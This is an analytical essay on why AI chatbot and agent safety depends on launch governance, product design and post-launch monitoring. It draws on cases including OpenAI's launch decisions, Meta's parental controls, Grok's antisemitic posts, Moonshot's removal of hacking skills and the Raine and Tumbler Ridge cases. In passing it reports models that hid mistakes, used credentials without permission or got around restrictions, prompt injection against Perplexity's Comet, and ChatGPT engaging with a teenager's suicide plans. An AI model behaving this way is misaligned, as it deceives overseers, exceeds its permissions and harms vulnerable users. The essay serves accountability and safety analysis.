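Suppose a company gives the new version of a chatbot to 50,000 users and leaves another 50,000 with the old one. The next day, 25,000 users of the old version return (50%), compared with 25,500 users of the new one (51%). The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 50,000), or about 0.32 percentage points. The observed rise of one percentage point is more than three times as large. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large only about once in 600 trials, so the company can be confident that the gain is real.

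Now suppose the new version also seriously harms one user in 10,000, perhaps by encouraging a delusion. In a test group of 50,000, that is about five people. The data doesn't label them as harmed, and any who have become attached to the chatbot are counted as users who returned.

Labelling the cases perfectly would not help much. If the old version harmed one user in 20,000 and the new version harmed one in 10,000, the company would expect two or three cases in one group and five in the other, a difference that often arises by chance. It would need roughly 470,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this doubling at the usual level of statistical significance. Yet ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, so a harm to one in 10,000 would affect 50,000 people.

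The people deciding on the launch therefore see a precisely measured gain and, at best, a tester's unease. They can correct for this by having staff read some of the conversations behind the numbers, starting with those of users whose time in the product rose most. This takes time and raises privacy problems, but it can show why people are coming back. The company could also agree in advance that a rise in return visits will never by itself outweigh an unresolved objection from its testers.

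### Daily users and the Code Orange memo

OpenAI seemed to accept part of this criticism in August 2025. "Our goal isn't to hold your attention," it wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). It said it cared more about whether people had done what they came for than about time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product was often a sign of success. It had changed how it used feedback after the April update and was working on ways to measure long-term usefulness. It also said it tracked how regularly users came back, which it took as a sign that they found ChatGPT useful.

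In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack told the Times that he described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that he said the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

This goal does not directly contradict the August statement. Someone who asks one question and leaves adds as much to a count of daily users as someone who talks for five hours, and the count can also rise because new people try the product. OpenAI's defence of the measure is also partly right, since people return to things they find useful.

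However, dependence raises both the return rate and the number of daily users. That number falls when a person gets good advice on Monday and needs nothing more until the following week. Someone who had read in August that OpenAI didn't want to hold their attention would probably be surprised by a company-wide push for more daily use. The message also described the safer model's lack of appeal as a competitive problem. The same month, Altman said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company gave users a choice of personalities, including a "friendly" one.

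The memo is good evidence of the pressure on later launch decisions, but it doesn't show that OpenAI removed a particular safeguard to reach the 5% target. OpenAI could strengthen its defence by asking users weeks after a conversation whether ChatGPT's help had turned out well, and by giving its teams a target for those answers too.

### Parental controls at Meta

Meta's staff and leaders disagreed about whether to build a safeguard at all. New Mexico's attorney general sued the company in December 2023, alleging that it had failed to protect children on its platforms, and later obtained internal messages about its AI chatbots. According to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*, which draws on a Reuters report, a filing in the case indicates that Zuckerberg opposed "explicit" conversations between chatbots and minors but rejected parental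 controls. One employee told another that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but that the generative AI group's leaders had pushed back, "stating Mark decision".

Meta accused the attorney general of "cherry picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". The employee's message is second-hand evidence, since the employee was repeating what managers had said about Zuckerberg's decision, and the quoted part doesn't include the reasons for it. Messages from Zuckerberg or a record of the decision would be stronger evidence.

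If the allegation is correct, Zuckerberg set a limit on what the chatbots should say to children but rejected a protection that would have helped when the chatbots exceeded it. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots could hold sexual fantasy conversations with minors and that Zuckerberg had wanted looser restrictions on the chatbots. A spokesperson denied that Meta had overlooked protections for children and teenagers.

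In October 2025 Meta announced that it would build new parental controls, and in January 2026 it stopped teenagers from using its AI characters until the controls were ready. These steps show that the company could offer parental controls and could manage for a time without teenagers using the characters, but not who rejected the idea of controls earlier, or why.

### GPT-4 in India

A safety body can object to a launch only if someone brings the launch to it. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful models. In its October 2023 response to the UK government's request for AI safety policies, Microsoft said the companies had defined capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment". It said they had used the process for GPT-4.

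Former directors of OpenAI have described a less orderly process. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book extract by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told OpenAI's board that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one. The summary also reports that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and that Altman had not told the board.

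The matter came up again in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a repost of Business Insider's trial report, describes deposition testimony from Tasha McCauley, another former director. She said Altman had wrongly claimed that the legal department had told him a model didn't need a safety review before its launch in India. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman once incorrectly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board.

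These witnesses may be describing two different events. Hagey's account concerns a Microsoft test of GPT-4 in 2022, but the Business Insider report says the model launched in India was GPT-4 Turbo, which came later. Piedmont Exedra's report on the same day in court mentions GPT-4 Turbo but not India. It says Musk's lawyer asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, to assume that Altman had released that model without a review and falsely told others that none was required. Schizer, whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe. He was giving an opinion on assumed facts, so his answer is not evidence that Altman did these things.

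Microsoft's public statements don't rule out the test. When its Bing chatbot alarmed users in February 2023, the company told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". It didn't say which models it used later in the testing. Its October statement could still be accurate if the joint board reviewed GPT-4 between the Indian test and the wider release, and if Microsoft didn't count a test on members of the public as a deployment. According to Fortune (2023), people in India appear to have encountered the chatbot's disturbing behaviour months before it became famous elsewhere. If they were talking to GPT-4, a review before the test might have prevented this.

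Altman said "I believe so" when asked on the stand whether he was completely trustworthy, according to Bloomberg Government. The jury sided with him and OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk argued that Altman and Brockman had abandoned a charity's mission to enrich themselves, so the verdict doesn't establish whether a model skipped its safety review.

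Whichever model was involved, Murati's testimony suggests a precaution. The safety board could send its decision in writing to the engineers who switch the model on, and they could refuse to proceed without it. If a chief executive can pass on the board's approval or a lawyer's exemption by word of mouth, everyone else depends on that one person's account.

### The limits of a board's power

OpenAI's directors had the authority to overrule Altman, and in November 2023 they dismissed him. Piedmont Exedra quotes McCauley as explaining that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Those doubts matter for safety because directors don't run the company and can hardly block a dangerous launch if nobody tells them about it.

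Altman's dismissal lasted only days. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to quit, and the directors reinstated him. Rosie Campbell, the safety researcher who later left over the closure of her team, signed a letter calling for his return. She testified that she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would be even less devoted to AI safety. By spring 2025, only one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman remained on the board.

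The directors probably lost support by being slow to explain their reasons, and the dispute was more about Altman's honesty than about any single release. But a board that wanted to stop a launch over his objections would face some of the same difficulty, because its formal authority would be of little use if most of the staff were prepared to leave with him.

### Releases that companies held back

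Companies sometimes decide against a launch. Meta says it never launched one chatbot that failed 66.8% of the tests on child exploitation in the company's own red-teaming. Damon McCoy, a professor at New York University, cited the red-team results as an expert witness in the New Mexico case. NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* presents them as evidence about Meta's chatbots in general, with violations "up to 67% of the time".

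If Meta is right, its testing worked as it should, because testers found a serious danger and the company did not release the product. The figure would then be little evidence of how well the chatbots Meta did release protected children. Those chatbots' scores on the same tests, and the score Meta required for a launch, would be much more informative.

In November 2026, Anthropic made a broader decision to put the general release of new frontier models on hold until its filters against misuse improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic wanted safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development. This is the opposite of model-level framing, because a new model's release depends on a product-level safeguard however well the model does in its own tests.

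Chief executive Dario Amodei announced the hold together with a separate delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the next model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the training delay was mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, when new shareholders might have preferred to hear about new products.

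*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that responsible choices of this kind spread because they attract recruits, and rivals then copy them. Amodei says Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points" for the sake of its mission. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replies that the company sometimes sacrifices its near-term interests to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice.

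The hold supports Amodei's side of that argument, but its value depends on how it ends. Anthropic imposed it voluntarily and can lift it once it judges the filters good enough, much as it dropped its promise nine months earlier to pause development. A hold on "general release" also allows access by selected customers and use inside the company. The public could judge the hold better if Anthropic stated how often the filters fail now and how low that rate must be before releases resume.

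### OpenAI's promise to block launches over behaviour

After the April update, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and to let behaviour problems, including those with reliability and personality, stop a release. It also committed to "blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals," even when A/B results look good. Under that rule, the Model Behavior team's unease could have been enough to stop HH.

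Public evidence does not show whether OpenAI has kept this promise. In July 2025, Georgetown Law found that the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them. GPT-5, released the following month, was less validating than GPT-4o. A stricter launch process could explain this improvement, but OpenAI could also have achieved it through training alone, without giving anyone the power to stop a release.

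Later evidence is also indirect. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a formal process for investigating and publicly reporting unexpected or concerning model behaviour, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials Without Permission* (2026). This is useful, but it is different from blocking a launch. OpenAI's pause in staff access to its long-horizon model is closer to that, because the company restricted the model after seeing how it behaved. However, that was an internal deployment, and the problem was that the model got around its restrictions, not that it flattered users.

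The lack of a well-known blocked launch isn't good evidence that OpenAI broke its word, because companies rarely announce the versions they decide not to release. The results for Meta's unlaunched chatbot, for example, became public through a lawsuit. A sycophancy score in a system card wouldn't prove that OpenAI kept its promise either, since a company can record a score and ignore it when deciding whether to launch. The most convincing evidence would be a launch record that gave the score needed to pass, listed the testers' objections, and named the person who accepted or overruled them.

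## Turning a tested model into a safe product

A company can follow every one of its launch rules and still release an unsafe product if it tested only the model. Testers often question a model in short, separate conversations, which leaves out much of what users will encounter. The product built around that model may remember earlier chats, search the web, follow pages of hidden instructions and talk to the same person for six hours.

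*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in the setting where people will use it. For a self-driving car, that includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. The paper calls this "downstream" safety. Work on frontier AI is typically "upstream", assessing a model in general, for example by testing whether it will explain how to make a bomb.

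### The argument that safety depends on context

In March 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the case against model-level framing in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*. Their argument is mainly about misuse, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether an output does harm usually depends on what somebody does with it.
2. The model often has no information about that, and a person with bad intentions can withhold it.
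3. The model therefore can't reliably separate harmful requests from harmless ones that look the same. It has to answer both or refuse both.
4. Refusing both usually costs too much, so the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model.

Their best example is phishing. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline at work and ask the reader to click a link, as a real colleague's email would. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never receives. The model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails, which would stop a great deal of legitimate work. The link itself can be checked with an email scanner or against a list of known bad web addresses.

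A disinformation campaign could similarly ask a perfectly truthful model to summarise real news stories, then add the misleading context separately. Narayanan and Kapoor also apply the argument to biological weapons, since most of an attacker's questions would be about general biology. They add that the dangerous information was already on the internet and that the laboratory work was the hard part. That claim depends on what models could do in early 2024, so it is less secure now than the point about context.

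Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. The essay originally listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person in the picture agreed. They accepted the correction but still think it is worthwhile for a model to refuse all nude images, because users lose far less than they would if it refused all emails.

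So the argument depends largely on how much legitimate use a blanket refusal would block. If it would block little, a model-level safeguard can work without information about the context. The company needs some other protection for requests such as emails or computer code, where a blanket refusal would block a lot of legitimate use.

The argument also applies less well to a person in despair than to a criminal. Someone in distress often tells a chatbot a lot about their situation, so the context exists, but it may be spread over hundreds of messages or be in an earlier chat. The company may also know something relevant, such as the user's age, that it hasn't passed on to the model. A product can make these problems better or worse.

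Narayanan and Kapoor think the view that safety is a property of the model persists because it would be convenient for everyone if it were true. A company could then determine whether a model was safe before releasing it, and would owe compensation only if the model failed to meet its guarantee.

### Protections that travel with the model

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI policy, replied two months later in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*. He argued that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor say that model training and red-teaming are useful but not enough.

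Safeguards are worth putting in the model because, unlike a filter, they are present in every app that uses it, including apps from small companies with no safety staff.

This matters even more for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. The developer's filters, age checks and account bans don't come with the files, and a person planning a crime has no reason to add them, so the only safeguards left may be those trained into the model. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) notes that a developer that has released a model this way is less able to restrict access, monitor use or update the safeguards.

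### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In July 2026, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and found that its safeguards didn't block offensive hacking work. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model helped "without pushback".

For the successor model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried to remove some of the hacking ability itself. The company found that the model's hacking skill rose steadily as training continued (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning, so it removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

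The company then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Each had three attempts to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the uncut version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, the released version on 81%, and the older K3 on 33.3%.

The cuts raised the model's failure rate on the tasks from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker would still succeed on about four out of five. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly cite this result as support for their argument. Many of the skills a model uses to fix software also help it break software, so Moonshot couldn't remove the harmful use without damaging the useful one.

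Removing material does have an advantage over training a refusal, because it leaves no refusal for a user to talk the model out of. Since the weights are open, somebody who wants the missing skill can try to train it back in, but that takes data, expertise and computing power.

Moonshot said it aimed only to keep its open models from "extend[ing] the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This resembles the test Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, which measures "marginal risk", the danger a release adds to what already exists. But the companies behind closed models can watch for attacks and close accounts, so another open model is a fairer comparison. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so the cuts lowered K3.1 Pro's score from above that model's to below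 it. K3.1 Pro remained a very capable hacking tool that anyone could use, but Moonshot published the figures that show this, and the safeguard did about what the company had promised.

### Long conversations

OpenAI controls its own product and can add many more layers of safeguards, but in August 2025 it acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly mention a crisis line when someone first talks about suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented. The company didn't say how long this took or how often it happened.

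Even if a model's replies don't become less safe as a conversation goes on, a longer conversation is riskier because every reply is another chance to fail. Suppose a hypothetical model gives a seriously unsafe reply in 0.1% of turns, where a turn is one message and its answer. If the turns are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in *n* turns is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 1% over ten turns and about 39% over 500.

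If the model also degrades, so that its failure rate climbs steadily from 0.1% on the first turn to 0.5% on the 500th, the chance of at least one failure over the whole conversation rises to about 78%. Testers could hardly distinguish this model from the stable one using ten-turn conversations, because its failure rate barely changes in the first ten turns. Running more of these short tests wouldn't show them how often the model fails at turn 400.

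In practice, turns aren't independent. A model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so one bad answer can make another more likely. The same average failure rate of 0.1% could come entirely from one conversation in a hundred, in which the model fails on a tenth of its turns. Then only about 1% of 500-turn conversations would contain an unsafe reply, instead of the 39% expected if turns were independent, but each of those would contain around 50. Such clustered failures could well be more dangerous, particularly if they happen in conversations with people in distress. A company can't tell which pattern it has from the failure rate per reply alone.

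OpenAI was still working on better tests for emotional distress when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that an update on October 3 led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the desired behaviour. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, OpenAI also reported that the updated model was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations.

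Product-level measures such as ChatGPT's break reminders help only partly. A break may help the user, but if they return to the same chat, the model still works from the same several hundred messages. Starting a new chat would clear those messages, along with any warning signs in them.

### Notes that carry a warning into the next chat

Someone might say on Monday that they want to hurt a former partner, then open a new chat on Thursday and ask how to find out where a person lives, which looks like an ordinary question by itself. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes what the company calls safety summaries, which it developed to keep warnings like Monday's.

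ChatGPT's safety summaries are short factual notes about what a user said in an earlier conversation, written by a separate model trained for safety reasoning. The system keeps each note for a limited time and uses it only if it bears on a serious safety concern. With the note, ChatGPT can refuse to give harmful details in a later conversation, try to calm the situation or suggest something safer. The notes are separate from the general memory that personalises replies. They currently cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, though OpenAI may extend the method to biology and cybersecurity.

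This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor, because the product gives the model context it would otherwise lack. But that context is limited to what the user has told ChatGPT, so a summary can't include a fake web page that a fraudster never mentions.

OpenAI reported the following improvements in how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response in simulated high-risk conversations:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
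|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

These appear to be relative gains, and OpenAI published no starting rates. A relative gain of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, which would leave users with very different protection. But the starting rate can't have been above two-thirds, because a 50% increase would then take it past 100%. So before the update, ChatGPT must have failed at least a third of the time in the long self-harm tests, or at least half the time if OpenAI meant percentage points.

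That figure and the 95% reliability OpenAI had reported seven months earlier can both be correct, because the tests and possibly the models were different, and OpenAI designed the later tests to be especially difficult. But a parent who had read the 95% figure would have had little idea that a harder set of long conversations could produce such a different result.

In more than 4,000 evaluations by OpenAI, the notes also averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistaken note could make ChatGPT suspicious of someone for reasons they can't see. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes in ordinary chats.

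### The instructions behind Grok's antisemitic posts

A product can also make a model behave worse than it did in testing. In July 2025 xAI's Grok, which replies to posts on Elon Musk's social network X, published antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and said the underlying model wasn't the cause. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI updated code "upstream" of the chatbot late on July 7 and accidentally restored outdated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours.

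The instructions described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. They also told it to reflect the tone of each post in its reply. A chatbot that follows this instruction will tend to write like an extremist when it replies to one.

If xAI's account is right, no test of the model alone could have caught the problem, because the update introduced the harmful instructions. But a model with firmer training might still have refused to write antisemitic posts in any tone, and Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". A filter between the model and X could also have blocked the posts, but if there was one, it let them through.

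xAI had already had a warning. In May 2025 an employee got around its code review and changed the chatbot, which then brought up false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that the company responded by promising measures to make Grok more reliable. Two months later, a faulty set of instructions still reached the public.

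Web search then helped prolong the July failure. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quoted xAI's explanation of a fault in the newer Grok 4. The model had no surname, so when someone asked for it, the model searched the web and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme. xAI changed the prompts again to fix this.

A company can change a system prompt quickly, so a mistake in one can reach every user overnight. The model and the prompt both determine what the chatbot writes, so a company that spends weeks testing a new model but only minutes reviewing a new prompt has checked only one of them thoroughly.

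### One behaviour for users of every age

OpenAI has said it historically specified "a single ideal model behavior" for all ChatGPT users, and began adding protections for under-18s as the product grew. A single standard makes a model easier to test, because each question has one right answer. But a frank answer to the same question about sex, alcohol or extreme dieting might suit a forty-year-old and harm a fourteen-year-old.

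Once a company has separate rules for teenagers, protecting them depends on identifying them as well as on how the model behaves. Suppose 100 of a product's 1,000 users are under 18, and the product correctly identifies 90 of them but mistakes 45 of the 900 adults for teenagers. If the model follows the teenage rules 99% of the time for users identified as teenagers, it will do very well in tests. But it will follow those rules in only about 89% of the cases where it should, because the product treats the other ten teenagers as adults. The company could identify more of those ten by treating users of uncertain age as minors, but more adults would then lose access to things they are entitled to see.

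### Agents without safety reports of their own

The product built around a model matters most when the model works as an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with tools, for example by clicking through websites, editing files or sending messages. An agent's mistakes can cost money or expose private data before anyone reads its output. In Anthropic's pilot with office software, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated with misuse that it mostly refused in conversation, which suggests that good behaviour in chat doesn't always carry over to work with tools.

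*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a project led by Leon Staufer at the University of Cambridge, looked for public safety information on 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Only four had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information about outside testing for 23. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer said many developers "tick the AI safety box" by concentrating on the underlying language model. His team judged that 13 of the agents had frontier levels of autonomy, and developers had disclosed a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of those.

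Like the scores for the White House commitments, the index measures disclosure. Its researchers read documents and tried some demonstrations but did not test how the agents behaved. They gave the companies four weeks to submit corrections, and the developers of only four agents sent substantive comments. The missing reports therefore don't prove that the agents are unsafe, but customers can't tell whether a test went unpublished or never took place.

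A model's system card can leave out risks that depend on how a product uses the model. In 2025, security researchers found that Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, could treat text on a malicious web page as a command, an attack called prompt injection. Other researchers extracted data from services that users had connected to Comet. The danger of such an attack depends on which pages the agent visits and which accounts it can open, and the model's developer can't know either in advance. Perplexity has published research on reducing prompt injection, but the index found no safety evaluation of Comet itself.

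Responsibility for safety is harder to trace when several companies contribute to a product. HubSpot's Breeze lets businesses assemble their own agents, which run on OpenAI's models. By default, a person must approve an agent's actions, but agents that start automatically can work without approval. Even if OpenAI tested the model, HubSpot tested its platform's security, and the business chose sensible settings, the finished agent could still be untested. The index warns that regulators and buyers "may risk false assurance from model-only documentation".

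Outside China, almost all the agents depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models. This strengthens the case for good model-level safeguards, because an improvement to one model can reach hundreds of products. A new weakness would spread just as widely.

### Tests for the whole product

A company can test for most of these problems by using its own product as customers will, on test accounts with every feature switched on. When it builds on another lab's model, it may be the only party able to do so. The model's developer doesn't have the finished product. Beyond the model's own tests, it needs to do at least the following:

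- Put the same risky message at turn 5, turn 50 and turn 500 of similar conversations, and report the failure rate at each point. An average across all three would hide a rise.
- Spread warning signs over several chats and several days, with memory on and then off. Other test accounts should have innocent histories, such as a crime novelist's, to check that the product doesn't become suspicious of everyone who mentions violence.
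- Repeat the main safety tests after any change to the system prompt, memory or search, and give the change to a small share of users first. A few trial replies to extremist posts might have exposed Grok's faulty instructions before the public saw them.
- Open accounts as a fourteen-year-old who gives their real age, a fourteen-year-old who claims to be 25, and someone who hasn't logged in, and compare what each one receives.
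- Plant hostile instructions in the web pages, emails and files that an agent will read. Testers should also check that it asks before spending money and that a user can stop it halfway through a task.
- Turn off one safeguard at a time. If nothing changes, that safeguard may not be working, and if everything fails, the product depends on a single layer.

Three conversation lengths, three kinds of account, memory on or off, search on or off and two versions of the system prompt make 72 set-ups. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 100 conversations in each set-up, the company would need 300 conversations per set-up, or 21,600 in total. If they were divided equally among 5, 50 and 500 turns, the model would produce about four million replies. Automated testers could run these conversations at a modest cost for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Finding a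 failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations would take about 100 times as many conversations.

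## Watching for harm after launch and acting on it

Testers can try only a small part of what hundreds of millions of users will do with a chatbot, so a company also has to look for harm after launch. A working response has five steps:

1. Detect. Automated systems pick out messages or accounts that may involve harm.
2. Review. A trained person reads the flagged material in context.
3. Decide. Somebody with the authority to do so judges what the case requires.
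4. Act. The company closes the account, alerts a parent or calls the police.
5. Correct the product. Engineers change whatever allowed the harm, so that the next user is safer.

Each step depends on the one before, and even a perfect detector protects nobody if no one reads what it flags.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles the first four steps when a user may be planning violence. Its detectors include classifiers, reasoning models and software that recognises copies of known files. Reviewers look at the conversation around a flag and the account's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, close the account or refer the case for a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. If investigators find an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police. OpenAI published this description in April 2026, after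 the two deadliest failures discussed below, so it doesn't show how the system worked when they happened.

### The flagged messages in the Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided in it about his distress. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August.

The family's *First Amended Complaint*, written by their law firm, Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with a score above 50% and 23 with a score above 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT had stored his age, 16, in its memory, and by March he was using it for nearly four hours a day. The family alleges that OpenAI never stopped a conversation, and that ChatGPT sometimes engaged with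 his plans and discouraged him from letting his family see the signs.

If these figures are right, detection worked fairly well on text. It failed on an image he uploaded on the last day, scoring it 0% for self-harm risk although months of earlier messages made its meaning plain. A classifier that scores each item separately can easily make that mistake. The weekly count alone should have drawn attention to the account. OpenAI's logs would show whether the live system produced the same scores at the time.

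The larger failure seems to have come after detection. The human review that OpenAI described in August 2025 was for users who planned to harm others, so flags for self-harm may not have reached a human reviewer.

The family points out that ChatGPT refuses requests for copyrighted text, so OpenAI clearly knew how to make it refuse. The comparison is imperfect because a user loses little when a chatbot won't reproduce a book, whereas ending a conversation with a suicidal teenager might leave him more alone. The stronger criticism is that OpenAI had no response, such as telling an adult, between continuing the conversation and ending it.

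OpenAI now lets parents link their account to their teenager's, and they may receive an alert if the system and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) said adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact in a similar way. Neither feature helps a teenager whose parents haven't linked the accounts, or an adult who has nobody to name.

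OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that a full reading of his chats shows the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from several years before he first used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that, according to OpenAI, he also told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the original complaint used the chats selectively, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal.

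These are serious points about causation, and nobody can settle them from excerpts. But the 100 directions to seek help suggest that OpenAI's product detected the danger at least that often. The model-level safeguard worked some of the time, and the family's complaint is largely about what the company did with the same information.

OpenAI also argued that Adam had misused the product. PC Gamer reported that the company cited its terms of use, which require customers to follow usage policies that prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. This argument fits poorly with the company's promise to monitor and enforce those policies, because if such conversations broke the rules, every flagged message was a reason for someone at OpenAI to look at the account.

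A California court has grouped many of the lawsuits about ChatGPT and mental health, including the Raine case (*Order Re*, 2026). The proceedings are moving slowly. In August, MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that the judge had just approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers.

### The account OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

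In June 2025 a ChatGPT user in British Columbia described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that about a dozen employees discussed what to do. Some saw signs of possible real violence and urged senior managers to contact the police. OpenAI banned the account, but management decided not to contact the police because the case did not meet the company's threshold of a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

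According to the authorities, the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home on February 10, 2026. She then killed five children and a staff member at a school in Tumbler Ridge before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

Detection and review had both worked eight months earlier, but OpenAI did not refer the account to the police, at least partly because of how it had written its rule. In a February 26 letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that OpenAI had since made its referral criteria more flexible. They now cover a user who poses a risk of imminent violence without discussing "the target, means, and timing" in a chat. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would refer the June account to the police.

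The ban also failed, because Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it found this account only after the authorities released her name. Banning a dangerous person without a referral can make them harder to watch, since the company can no longer monitor them and nobody else knows there is a reason to. O'Leary promised better detection of returning users, a direct contact for Canadian police and periodic checks of the thresholds in the automated systems.

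She wrote that OpenAI had brought in outside experts to help refine its criteria "several months ago", which was probably before the shooting. Global News asked the company exactly when the criteria changed. The date matters because, if the new criteria were in force before February 10, OpenAI could have rechecked the accounts it had banned the previous summer and might have reported this one to the police in time. Canada's AI minister later asked OpenAI to recheck the past year's flagged messages, and The Logic reported that Altman told him such reassessments were already under way.

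In April Altman apologised in a letter to the town, saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". The Government of British Columbia (2026) has said OpenAI's commitments have "yet to be matched by meaningful action" for the people most affected. The province and the local school district have since sued OpenAI, according to The Boundary Sentinel's *B.C. sues OpenAI over alleged failure to warn police*.

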